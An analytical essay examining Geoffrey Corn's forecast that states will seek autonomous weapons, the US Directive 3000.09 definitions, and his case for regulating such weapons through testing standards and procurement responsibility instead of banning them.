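# Geoffrey Corn's argument that autonomous weapons are militarily inevitable

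## Who Geoffrey Corn is and what he means by an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, in the usual sense, selects and attacks targets after activation with no further human decision. Governments, armed forces and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about whether international law should ban such weapons, restrict them, or leave them to the existing rules of war. Geoffrey S. Corn, an American law professor and retired Army lawyer, joined that debate in 2014 and published his position in a 2016 book chapter, *Autonomous weapons systems*. He expects that states will very probably seek these weapons because they could bring military gains at less risk to a state's own soldiers. He concludes that lawyers should work on the conditions for fielding them and give up the demand for an outright ban.

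The accuracy of that forecast depends heavily on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Corn's definition is much narrower than the one in US policy.

### An Army lawyer's career, and one text in two versions

Corn spent 21 years as an Army officer. According to his Texas Tech University faculty page, *Geoffrey S. Corn*, he served as a tactical intelligence officer in Panama and earned a law degree in 1992. He went on to serve as chief prosecutor of the 101st Airborne Division, supervising defense counsel for the western United States, chief of international law for the Army in Europe, and a teacher at the Army's law school. He retired as a lieutenant colonel in 2004, according to his ICC Forum profile, and then worked for the Army as a civilian, as its senior adviser on the law of war. In 2005 he moved to South Texas College of Law Houston, where he taught for 17 years. He joined Texas Tech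 in the summer of 2022 (Ramsey, 2022, *Saluting Our Veterans*), where he holds a chair in criminal law and directs the Center for Military Law and Policy.

His scholarship is mostly about the law of armed conflict, the international law on how wars are fought, which many lawyers call international humanitarian law. He is the lead author of a textbook on it with the subtitle *An Operational Approach*, and he has testified as an expert at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and before the military commission at Guantanamo. The subtitle fits the man. On autonomous weapons, too, he starts from what a commander wants from a weapon and what the law can reasonably ask of that commander. (Gary Corn, another former Army lawyer, who writes on military AI, is a different person. Both men are among the authors of a second textbook, *National Security Law and the Constitution*.)

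Autonomous weapons are a minor subject in Corn's work. The university's list of his selected publications ends in 2022, and its entries from 2019 onward deal with criminal procedure, national security law, war crimes and the protection of civilians. Corn set out his forecast in one text, which exists in two versions.

In *Readings*, a post on the legal blog Lawfare, Kenneth Anderson (2014) introduced the first version, "Autonomous Weapon Systems: Legal Consequences of 'Taking the Man Out of the Loop'", as a "relatively rough working draft" of 20 pages. The abstract, which Anderson reprinted, already contains the main legal points of the later chapter: the comparison between a weapon and a soldier, the demand for strict checks before fielding, and the proposal to hold procurement officials responsible. It contains no estimate of how likely states are to build the weapons.

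Cambridge University Press published the revised version online in August 2016, as a 34-page chapter in a collection on the law and ethics of autonomous weapons. The new title replaced "legal consequences" with "managing the inevitability", a much bolder phrase than anything in the text. Corn describes the development, purchase and use of these weapons as "a very likely evolution of modern warfare". He writes "almost inevitable" only once, in the conclusion, about attempts to build machines that reason like soldiers. In the same passage, he says that whether those attempts will succeed "is yet to be seen".

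### The law that a weapon has to satisfy

Corn judges a weapon by the legal standard for a soldier, so his argument relies on three principles of the law of armed conflict. An enemy radar station on the edge of a town can illustrate them.

Distinction is the rule that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, such as a radar, and never at civilians or their houses. The rule also covers careless attacks. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective and bombardment that treats several separate military targets in a town as one.

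Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. If the attackers expect the strike on the radar to kill people in nearby houses, they must hold off when that harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no formula for comparing lives with military advantage. The test depends on what the attackers could expect when they decided, so the eventual death toll does not settle whether they met it.

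Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take before and during the attack to spare civilians, such as confirming that the radar is what it seems to be, choosing a smaller warhead, or waiting until the street is empty.

The United States has not joined the 1977 protocol, though it accepts all three principles as law. A machine would need different abilities to apply them. Software might handle some cases of distinction as a problem of recognition, since a radar emits signals that a house does not. Proportionality requires comparing things that have no common unit, which people usually call judgment.

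### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" in Corn's title is military shorthand for the sequence of finding, choosing and attacking a target. Three common phrases describe what part, if any, a person plays in that sequence. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these phrases to official US categories.

With a human in the loop, a person selects a target or a specific group of targets, and the weapon attacks only those. Official policy classes such weapons as semi-autonomous. The person doesn't have to steer the weapon, since some guided missiles find their own way after launch to a target a human has picked. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone needing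 to step in.

The same machine can move between these categories. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, since the drones can carry out a whole mission while a person supervises. But in 2023 its chief executive said the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts that person in the loop. The armed force that uses the drones decides how much of their autonomy to switch on.

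### Directive 3000.09

The official American definition comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually cited as Directive 3000.09. The department issued it in November 2012, amended it in 2017, and replaced it in January 2023 with a new version under the same title. Under the current version, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The Congressional Research Service notes that the directive's categories depend mainly on the human operator's role and have little to do with technical sophistication. The directive does not cover mines. There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon.

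The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. The think tank CSIS pointed out before the 2023 reissue, in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the department's policy. The department requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has deliberately left "appropriate" flexible, arguing that the right level varies with the weapon, the setting and the kind of fighting. The judgment covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and it does not have to include manual control. A commander who studies a stretch of desert, satisfies herself that no civilian radar operates there, and launches a radar-hunting munition for a two-hour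 search has exercised such judgment, although she will never see or choose the particular radar that it hits. Contributors to the defense site War on the Rocks would like to drop the loop vocabulary because they think it suggests a continuous human oversight that even conventional weapons lack.

Corn read the 2012 directive as stricter than this. He describes it as requiring some human involvement in the targeting loop, and elsewhere as requiring that an autonomous weapon be "capable of exercising judgment analogous to that of a human" wherever targeting law is at stake. The second description, which requires judgment from the weapon itself, fits his subject better than it fits the directive, which is about the judgment of commanders and operators.

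The practical hurdle in the directive is a review in which three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, though Congress now requires the department to report any waiver. The 2023 rewrite mostly made this procedure easier to follow. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a new working group, but no major new limits on development.

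The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, ordered another update within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. News coverage up to early December did not report a new version, so it is unclear whether the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has issued one. The Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a draft defense bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" by law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

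### Corn's definition, and a weapon that fits only one of the two

Corn defines autonomous weapons as "weapons with the capacity to utilize artificial intelligence to replicate human cognitive reasoning". His definition concerns what happens inside the weapon and leaves out the human operator, on whom the official definition entirely depends. He even calls the soldier an autonomous weapon system, because soldiers must reason for themselves in battle no matter how well their officers have trained them.

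Corn does not keep to the definition throughout. He calls the anti-personnel landmine "quintessentially autonomous" because, once soldiers have laid it, weight or movement alone sets it off. He also says that the Phalanx, a system that defends US warships against incoming missiles, functions autonomously and relies on artificial intelligence to trigger its fire. But he adds that neither weapon can use reasoning to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. He tends to call machines that could do so "truly autonomous", and his forecast and proposed rules are about those machines.

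The comparison between the mine and the Phalanx also shows why reasoning matters so much to Corn. The mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, either may step on it, and most states have banned it. The Phalanx is no better at telling them apart, but hardly anyone objects to it because it shoots at fast, low-flying objects over open sea, where almost anything that sets it off will be a missile attacking the ship. Such a narrow setting can substitute for judgment, but Corn is interested in the weapon that would have to work without that help, for instance among civilians in a town.

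The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, falls between the two definitions. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The Harpy's crew launches it toward a region where they expect enemy air defenses, and it detects a radar's emissions and destroys the source. The crew chooses the region and the type of target, but nobody chooses the particular radar or has to approve the attack. Just Security therefore describes the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The classification is arguable because a weapon that attacks only a "specific target group" chosen by an operator counts as semi-autonomous, and one could try to describe the radars in a region as such a group. But the department's own examples, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla of ships, are narrower, and any radar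 that happens to be transmitting looks like too broad a category to fit.

Corn does not discuss the Harpy, but his treatment of the Phalanx leaves little doubt that he would not count the Harpy as an autonomous weapon. It reacts to a radar signal as a mine reacts to a footstep, though at greater range and with far better electronics. It does not assess whether the radar guides airliners or who lives beside it.

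The two definitions therefore produce two forecasts, which need different evidence. Under the directive's definition, Corn was hardly making a prediction when he said states would seek autonomous weapons, because the Harpy dates from the early 1990s, some twenty years before his first draft. The claim is bold under his own definition. Corn wrote in 2016 that, judging by public information, truly autonomous weapons would not be available to buy in the foreseeable future, and that many AI experts doubted they were even feasible. Anderson, who was broadly sympathetic, had said in 2014 that the draft seemed to concern machines far beyond where the technology was then heading.

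The official definition may move closer to Corn's. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for extending it to the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike, which would cover at least some of the decisions Corn had in mind. For now, each new drone that hunts without an operator counts as an autonomous weapon under the directive, but it is weaker evidence for Corn's forecast. It shows that a state will let a machine choose individual targets when the setting is narrow enough, but not whether any state wants a machine to do a soldier's reasoning.

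## The pressures that Corn expects to drive states, and the limits he sees

Corn argues that states want a machine that can do a soldier's reasoning because of what commanders have always wanted. Commanders look for weapons and tactics that let them dominate an enemy, they want precise results from limited resources, and they want to avoid getting their own people killed. He concludes that any technology that delivers precise effects at little risk to friendly troops will be "highly coveted", for reasons he thinks should be self-evident. He does not survey budgets or weapons programs to support this claim.

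Corn considers the wish to protect troops a serious motive. He writes that professional soldiers accept mortal risk, and that ordering them into it is one of the heaviest burdens of command. One of his examples is a weapon that would attack enemy ground forces in a populated area so that no friendly soldier had to. In the 2014 draft, he called protecting a state's own soldiers a moral and legal obligation. Anderson noted this with approval, and thought the wider debate had come to treat civilian protection as the only worthy value in war.

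Corn adds market forces, casualty aversion and rapid crisis management to these standing motives. He briefly defines each of the three and bases his forecast on their combined effect.

### Profit, and the buyers' uneven record

Corn uses "market forces" to mean the "immense profit potential" of developing and selling advanced weapons. A company that expects a large contract may pay for research before any military has asked for it, then look for a buyer. Corn describes developers who "ply their wares to military consumers". He names no company and gives no sales figures. The profit motive explains why companies will offer these weapons, but armed forces still have to choose to buy them.

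Armed forces have often chosen otherwise. In *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, a book and podcast, the political scientists Schneider and MacDonald trace US purchases of uncrewed weapons, which range from naval mines to remotely piloted aircraft. They argue that money and technical progress explain only part of the record. In the First World War, German and Austro-Hungarian submarines armed with torpedoes sank almost 5,000 merchant ships. The US Navy nevertheless let its own mine and torpedo industries decline after the war, because it wanted aircraft, submarines and carriers more. This neglect only delayed the weapons, since the Navy had to catch up when the next war began.

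### A myth that leaders believe

Corn gives two reasons why governments value low-risk weapons more than they used to. Armed forces now consist of volunteers, and strategic decision makers generally believe the public is averse to casualties, even when vital interests are at stake. For the second reason he cites Lacquement's *The Casualty-Aversion Myth* (2004). But Lacquement, then an Army officer teaching at the Naval War College, thought this belief was wrong. He argued that Americans weigh losses against the purpose of a war and take their cue from political leaders.

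Corn's evidence includes a poll from 1998 and 1999. Pollsters asked 623 military officers, 683 civilian leaders who had never served, and 1,001 members of the public how many American military deaths they would accept in three hypothetical missions.

| Mission | Officers | Civilian leaders | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilize a democratic government in Congo | 284 | 484 | 6,861 |
| Prevent Iraq from obtaining weapons of mass destruction | 6,016 | 19,045 | 29,853 |
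| Defend Taiwan against a Chinese invasion | 17,425 | 17,554 | 20,172 |

People can be generous when the lives are hypothetical, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But the public gave the highest figure every time, and the gap was very large for Congo.

This weakens Corn's argument less than the title of his source suggests. He claims only that leaders believe the public is averse to casualties, and Lacquement agrees that they do. The belief also changes how they fight. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO commanders kept their aircraft at 15,000 feet, where accurate targeting was harder and accidental civilian deaths were more likely. Corn's second force can therefore operate even if the public tolerates casualties better than its leaders suppose. It depends on officials' opinion, which could change but seems to have lasted. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that American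 policy has gone back to avoiding casualties over the past decade, after the costly wars that followed the September 11 attacks of 2001.

Appeals to soldiers' lives also don't always win support for a weapon. When the Pentagon considered canceling the Crusader artillery program, Army officials told members of Congress that cancellation would put soldiers at risk. According to Lacquement, the lobbying backfired and the program ended sooner than planned. Fear of casualties also worked against Streetfighter, a proposed class of small warships for fighting close to shore, because critics didn't want to risk even small crews. An uncrewed boat would avoid that objection, which supports Corn's argument.

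The history of drones offers better evidence for casualty aversion than anything Corn cites. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* describes a contest in American defense policy between a camp that wanted weapons that shortened the time needed to find and destroy a target and one that wanted to keep troops out of danger. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq shifted spending toward the second camp, and the United States bought drones that offered precision and protected its own forces. Carl Rhodes, reviewing the book for the Australian Army, thinks it gives too little weight to how useful drones were. He points out that the Predator could watch an area for longer than crewed aircraft could.

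Corn's reasoning also has a gap. Casualty aversion explains why a state would use drones, which already keep their pilots out of danger, but it doesn't explain why a state would take those remote pilots out of the decision to fire. Corn needs another reason for that step, and rapid crisis management seems most likely to provide one.

### Early action, tempo and machine speed

Corn defines rapid crisis management as "the interest in addressing emerging threats at the nascent stage". He gives no example and doesn't explain how an autonomous weapon would help. The most natural reading is that a government finds it politically easier to act while a threat is still small if it need not risk soldiers. Lacquement describes the opposite situation, in which leaders who feared casualties held back from using force in Bosnia between 1992 and 1994 and in Rwanda in 1994. He also warns that cheap, low-risk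 methods may tempt states to use force over marginal matters and then escalate to protect their prestige, a danger Corn doesn't mention. Remotely piloted drones and cruise missiles also let a government act early without sending troops.

Corn's word "rapid" could suggest that humans are too slow for modern combat, but other writers make that claim much more directly. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher, two military lawyers at the Naval War College, argued that future fighting may move too fast for human operators, and that a force without fully autonomous weapons would lose the initiative. They also argued that an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator, and that a single remotely operated aircraft can need scores of people to run it. All three arguments give states a reason to rely less on human operators, which casualty aversion does not.

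Corn mentions the "tempo of battle" in a passage about legal authority. In war, soldiers may attack enemy fighters on sight, without first trying to capture them. Corn thinks autonomous weapons should have the same authority, partly because an enemy who may be attacked at any moment has to keep reacting. If the law required machines to hold back where soldiers need not, the enemy would gain a respite. The tempo here comes from permission to shoot, so even a slow machine with that permission would help to set it. Corn also says that a robot replacing infantry would need to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones in a split second, because soldiers already have to. He cites the speed of an incoming missile to explain why the Phalanx gun is unlikely to fire at anything else.

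### What the landmine and the Phalanx suggest about which weapons come first

Corn's best evidence about which weapons armed forces will accept is the contrast between the Phalanx and the anti-personnel landmine. Neither can recognize a lawful target, but using the Phalanx gun on the open sea makes up for this, while laying a mine on a footpath does not.

Corn adds that many military leaders think the mine's tactical benefit is too small to justify the danger to civilians and to their own troops, and he cites a group of retired generals who called for a total ban in 1997. The United States still kept the weapon. Corn's explanation is that it reduced the danger by using mines that destroy themselves after a fairly short time and by limiting where troops may lay them. These measures made it less likely that a child would step on a mine, although the mine still could not recognize a child. Using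 the Phalanx on the open sea similarly makes it less likely to endanger civilians.

Corn calls the chance that something other than an attack will set off the Phalanx at sea "extremely remote". The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* describes an exception from 1996, when a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American A-6 Intruder in clear weather. The aircraft was towing a practice target made of radar-reflecting material. One accident in an exercise doesn't refute Corn's claim that such events are rare, but it does show how much the gun's safety depends on keeping friendly aircraft out of its way.

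People make the same mistake. On December 22, 2024, the human crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg decided to fire and shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea, which the U.S. Navy lists as a friendly fire incident. Corn compares weapons with soldiers and does not demand perfection of either, so the comparison should include human errors like this one.

Corn says that proportionality would be a minimal concern for a weapon confined to areas with few or no civilians, and that a weapon for a city would need a very different capacity to reason. If limiting where a weapon is used can replace the need for judgment, the first autonomous weapons should appear where almost anything that triggers them is a lawful target: against incoming missiles, against warships far from shipping lanes, or around military sites that civilians cannot enter. Corn doesn't say which uses would come first, but this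 order follows from his reasoning.

Schmitt and Thurnher's 2013 account fits this order. The United States then planned no lethal autonomous weapons except human-supervised ones for the local defense of crewed vehicles and installations. South Korea had begun to develop armed ground robots for the demilitarized zone on its northern border, where there are very few civilians.

One of Corn's three forces, the wish to spare soldiers, is strong in street fighting, where infantry take heavy losses. But street fighting is also where a machine would most need human judgment. States can buy simpler weapons for places with fewer people long before anyone solves that problem.

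### Why commanders may not want them

Near the end of the chapter, Corn questions his own forecast. He writes that even if a weapon could obey the law as reliably as a soldier, it is not self-evident that commanders would want it. His reason is mission command, the practice of telling subordinates the aim and trusting them to decide how to achieve it. The US Army manual he quotes bases this practice on "mutual trust, shared understanding, and purpose".

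Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to hold a bridge so that a supply column can cross, but the column takes another road. A good lieutenant sees that the bridge no longer matters and moves to protect the new route without waiting for orders. The captain relies on this because the two have trained together and the lieutenant knows what the captain is trying to achieve. Corn doubts that a machine could replace the lieutenant, because a field commander would have almost no chance to shape its reasoning. Corn suggests that this may be the weapon's "operational Achilles heel". He also finds it ironic that armed forces seem to value human judgment more as technology gets better at replacing it.

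The objection is strongest against machines that would replace subordinates. It has less force against a weapon like the Phalanx, which replaces a gunner's reflexes and doesn't need a relationship of trust with anyone. But the objection is hard to reconcile with Corn's definition of an autonomous weapon, since a machine that truly reproduced human reasoning might understand a commander's aim as well as a lieutenant does. Corn answers that a machine could reason well enough to obey the law and still lack the "human intellectual nuance" that mission command requires. He may be right, but he offers no argument for where the line between the two abilities would fall.

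In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, surveyed nearly a hundred senior officers at two American war colleges about their trust in military AI. Each officer read nine randomly varied scenarios about a new AI weapon or system and rated their trust in working with it from 1 to 5. Lushenko reports in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* that trust fell sharply when the system carried out lethal strikes autonomously, but rose when it protected friendly forces, spared civilians and contributed more to the mission. A lack of oversight lowered trust even when officers read that China or Russia was also adopting the technology.

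These answers reflect both sides of Corn's argument. Officers value protecting their own troops, as he expects, and they are wary of handing over the decision to kill. The sample was small and did not represent the US military as a whole, and trusting a hypothetical system is different from deciding to buy one. The next generation may also feel differently, since nearly 500 officer cadets to whom Lushenko put the same questions trusted the systems more and would accept more misidentified targets, particularly when the system contributed most to the mission.

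Experience may also reduce the reluctance. In 2017 Schneider and MacDonald reported that American ground troops under fire preferred support from aircraft with pilots aboard. CNAS, a Washington think tank, replied in 2018 that better drones would solve many of the troops' concerns. Better performance can remove distrust that comes from poor performance, but it is a weaker answer to Corn, because the commander he describes wants a subordinate who understands the plan.

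### How strong the forecast is

Corn attaches a different degree of confidence to each part of his forecast:

| What Corn predicts | His wording | Condition he attaches |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to build weapons that reason like soldiers will gain momentum | "almost inevitable" | None |
| States and military leaders will find such weapons attractive | "very likely" | The weapons become available |
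| States will develop, buy and use autonomous weapons | "a very likely evolution" | None in that sentence |
| Effective commanders will be reluctant to replace human subordinates | "very likely" | None |
| How military leaders will respond to the new technology | "ultimately speculative" | None |

The second and fourth rows are compatible. A general can see the appeal of a weapon and still hesitate to rely on it. The pressures also differ from group to group: manufacturers want profit, political leaders fear casualties, and officers in the field are concerned with mission command. In the United States, the armed services have real power over the outcome because they play the main part in budget decisions. Rhodes reports that Schneider and MacDonald found service culture did more to block uncrewed systems than arguments about capability did.

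The third row is harder to defend. Two pages before Corn calls the use of these weapons very likely, he says that many experts doubt whether anyone can build them. He also insists that no state may field one without a reliable way to confirm that it complies with the law. A forecast of use has to include those conditions and explain why a state would prefer an autonomous weapon to a remotely operated one.

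Corn's claim that someone will try to build autonomous weapons needs much less support. It requires only that a few governments or companies think the weapons are worth some research money, and his three forces make that very likely. Believing that the weapons are inevitable also makes attempts more likely. Schneider and MacDonald began their project after a Marine, in a room full of colleagues who distrusted drones under fire, remarked that "unmanned is inevitable" whether they liked it or not. They call the idea a myth, because people choose which weapons to build. But officials who accept the myth will fund the technology, and Strategic Studies Quarterly describes the result as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

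The word "inevitability" in Corn's title suits research into autonomous weapons far better than the weapons themselves. His premises support only the claim that militaries will probably use them in war if the technology works and commanders overcome their reluctance to use it, and Corn considers such reluctance very likely.

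## Why Corn wants regulation instead of a ban, and what he would require

Corn gives three reasons for regulating autonomous weapons instead of banning them. He thinks states will not accept a ban on weapons this useful. He fears that banning a weapon that can comply with the law of armed conflict would make soldiers lose respect for that law. He also sees no objection in principle to the weapons, since armies already field human soldiers who decide for themselves whom to shoot, sometimes unlawfully. This last reason does not depend on his forecast that states will want the weapons.

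### Whether states would accept a ban

Corn calls it "unrealistic" to demand or expect an outright ban on autonomous weapons, provided that developers treat the ability to tell lawful from unlawful targets as central. He thinks it equally unrealistic to expect international law to restrict their use substantially, for example by keeping them away from civilians.

A forecast that states will want a weapon doesn't by itself show that banning it is a mistake. Legislatures outlaw fraud knowing that people will still commit it. To show that a ban is a mistake, Corn would have to compare a world in which it restrains some states while others ignore it with a world in which more states build the weapons but mostly follow rules about them. He doesn't attempt this. His rules are also subject to the pressures he describes, because a government that wants a weapon badly enough to break a ban may want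 it badly enough to cut the testing short.

Mary Ellen O'Connell's 2023 essay *Banning Autonomous Weapons* does not discuss Corn, but it argues against the claim of inevitability. She writes that states that deploy the weapons despite a ban will be lawbreakers, and that the novelty of the technology is no defense. She points out that people used similar arguments when the airplane first made it possible to bomb undefended cities. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the forecast as a justification, but it is weaker against the practical claim that a ban would fail, since calling a state a lawbreaker protects civilians only if some government changes its behavior. O'Connell thinks existing law already forbids these weapons and that an express ban would mainly promote and teach that law. Her view depends on natural law, the idea that some legal principles bind states whether or not they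 agree to them, and the governments most interested in the weapons are unlikely to share it.

The record of earlier bans is mixed. Nearly every state has joined the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile. Syria joined in 2013, but its forces used chemical weapons afterward. Corn accepts the ban on poison gas because nobody can reliably direct gas at a chosen target, so he would not accept it as a precedent for banning a machine that could distinguish lawful targets from civilians.

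Landmines are a closer comparison, because they also kill without a further human decision. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Lewis, 2015) used their history to reach much the same conclusion as Corn. The United States, China, Russia and India stayed out of the 1997 Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. But states outside the treaty have generally complied with a milder 1996 protocol on how mines are made and where armies may lay them. Lewis would rather have partial compliance with such rules than a ban that the most important states refuse to sign. He concedes that some evidence shows an absolute ban creates a norm that influences even states that have not joined, as when the Ottawa Treaty put pressure on American policy. The demining charity MAG also credits the treaty with inspiring the 2008 convention against cluster munitions.

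Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the mine ban, according to *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift, 2026), with Poland's withdrawal taking effect last, on February 20, 2026. All five border Russia, and the Greek defense site Onalert reports that they cited the Russian threat (*Νάρκες κατά προσωπικού*, 2026). Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of its war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. Finland plans to acquire a million mines, according to *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026).

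These withdrawals support Corn's view that governments abandon a ban when they think they need the weapon. Corn had reported military doubts about the usefulness of mines, so the withdrawals also show how quickly such opinions can change. But each of the five states had belonged to the treaty for more than a decade, and most members remain in it. A ban that restrains most states for years has still kept many weapons out of use, even if states that fear invasion later leave.

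A ban on autonomy would be harder to police than a ban on mines. Inspectors can count mines, but a supervised drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. Lewis warns that states could break a ban undetected. Outsiders would have the same difficulty checking whether a state had followed Corn's testing rules.

### Whether a ban would cost the law soldiers' respect

Corn thinks the law of armed conflict depends on the people who fight. If it forbids a weapon that makes military sense and can be used within every other rule, he writes, soldiers may come to see the law as "a fiction at best". At worst, they may pretend to accept it while looking for ways around it.

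His evidence is thin, and he admits in a footnote that the concern is "highly subjective". He cites the reluctance of major military powers to join treaties such as the one on cluster munitions. He also cites the military experts who objected to the 2011 conviction of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina because they thought the judgment risked setting a standard incompatible with real operations. (An appeals court acquitted Gotovina the next year.) These examples show officers and governments resisting particular rules, but not that soldiers who think one rule unreasonable start breaking others. The landmine record suggests they need not, since the states that rejected the ban generally kept to the milder protocol. But the ban never bound those states, so their record doesn't show how they would react to being bound by a rule they thought unreasonable.

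The argument also covers only weapons that can comply with the law. It gives no reason to tolerate one that cannot.

### The soldier as an autonomous weapon

Corn's argument from principle begins with "compliance confidence", his term for how sure one can be that a soldier or a weapon will act within the law. No army can be completely sure of a soldier, but states may still send soldiers into battle because training, orders and discipline under a responsible commander make lawful conduct likely. Corn concludes that if a machine could be trusted as much to act lawfully, there would be "no normative infirmity" in using it. Otherwise, he says, no military or civilian leader may authorize it.

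This is a sound answer to anyone who demands a machine that never errs. But Corn assumes that obeying the law is all that matters when a weapon kills someone, and O'Connell disagrees. She argues that respect for human dignity requires a person to be present when the decision to kill is made, and that a machine could only imitate compassion, however well it behaved. Defenders of autonomous weapons can point out that artillery crews already kill people they never see. O'Connell could reply that a person still chose to fire at them. Better test results cannot settle this disagreement, and Corn does not address it.

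Marta Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), questions whether anyone can make the comparison between humans and machines. She was replying to Kevin Jon Heller, another lawyer who defends autonomous weapons, but much of what she writes applies to Corn. Nobody has good statistics on how often human soldiers and commanders attack the wrong target, so there is no baseline for judging a machine. States have not agreed on how much error is tolerable. And a machine's accuracy on the sample its testers used may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the next battlefield.

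Corn partly concedes the point about the baseline, writing that it is almost impossible to assess completely the risk that a human will break the law. He uses this as a reason to demand more of machines, whose software he thinks experts can examine. But nobody can show that a weapon is more reliable than a soldier without being able to measure the soldier's reliability. A state could avoid this problem by setting an absolute limit on errors instead of comparing weapons with soldiers.

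Bo also objects that real targeting involves both people and machines, as do its mistakes. She cites a report by the magazine +972 on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as possible targets. One source said that human staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mostly to check that the person was male. In such a case, it would be hard to tell whether a wrongful death resulted from human or machine error. This objection is weaker against the weapon Corn imagines, which works alone once launched, than against most military AI now in use.

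### Corn's rules, applied to a weapon against air defenses

Corn doesn't think armies can prepare a machine the way they prepare a soldier. After basic training, a recruit joins a unit, where the commander keeps teaching, correcting and punishing. A field commander can do almost none of this to a weapon's software. Corn compares the weapon to a replacement soldier sent straight from basic training into combat, but adds that even the replacement would start to absorb the unit's attitudes on arrival. Because the people who specify, test and approve the weapon determine most of its conduct before any commander receives it, Corn wants the main legal checks to happen during those stages.

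One task Corn suggests for such a weapon is finding and suppressing enemy air defenses. He mentions it in a single line, so the details here are only an illustration.

The armed force would first define the weapon's task and purpose, as an officer does in an order to a unit. The task might be to attack mobile missile launchers and their radars in open country, and the purpose might be to let friendly aircraft cross it. The definition would also cover the method of attack and any limits on use. These choices determine how much judgment the weapon needs. It would need far less over empty country than over a city. Corn compares this step to training a unit for a specific kind of mission, and he cites an inquiry that blamed inadequate training for abuses by American soldiers in Kosovo.

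The government would then set national compliance standards that every weapon must meet before entering service. Corn wants these standards to produce more confidence in a weapon than an army has in a trained soldier, because the field commander cannot correct the weapon later and because human defects often stay hidden until it is too late. His example is Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who massacred Afghan villagers in 2012. The stricter standard concerns how sure the state must be before fielding a weapon. In battle, Corn would hold the weapon to the same rules as a soldier, and he says it must also recognize when an enemy is out of the fight and no longer a lawful target.

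For the air-defense weapon, a standard might limit how often it may mistake an airport's radar for a military one. Corn proposes no figures and leaves the method of proving compliance outside his chapter. A calculation that is not his shows how much testing such a limit would require. If a weapon's true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, testers need enough error-free trials to bring that chance below 5%. They need 299 trials for an error rate below 1% and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. If they plan the 1% test to allow for one error, they need 473 trials.

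These numbers apply only if the trials represent the conditions of use. Three hundred flights against one radar in clear weather are little evidence of how the weapon would perform against a different radar in snow, next to an airport, with an enemy crew trying to deceive it. A change to the software may also make the earlier trials irrelevant.

Lawyers would use the test results in the weapons review, the legal examination that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for any new weapon. Corn writes that very few states have a robust program for these reviews, and he suspects that many buyers have relied on the producing country to do them. Any state that wants autonomous weapons would need a formal program, with lawyers who know the law of armed conflict well and have time to study the AI in depth. The lawyers could approve a weapon that carries some risk, and they could limit where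 it is used. For example, they might approve the air-defense weapon for open country but refuse it for cities.

### Who would stand trial

Corn also wants to change who is held responsible for violations. Under command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable if they knew of or should have foreseen their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent them. Corn proposes "procurement responsibility", which would apply the same liability to the official who approves an autonomous weapon. A commander who used the weapon intending to break the law would still be liable.

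Suppose the air-defense weapon destroys a civilian weather radar and kills its staff. If the testers never included weather radars, a court could find that the failure was foreseeable and the approval process inadequate, and convict the official who approved the weapon. If the testing was thorough and nobody could have foreseen the fault, the official would be innocent. Corn expects the threat of prosecution to make officials cautious. He places liability on the officials who make the decision, not on the technicians or lawyers who advise them.

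Other lawyers assign responsibility differently. In *AI Enabled Weapons*, Jenks and Roff propose a similar "acquisition accountability", but for the people responsible for reviewing weapons and checking compliance. Lewis would still hold commanders liable for knowingly deploying a weapon with poor targeting software in a city. Bo supports looking beyond the person nearest the weapon by pointing to aviation accidents in which investigators kept focusing on the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

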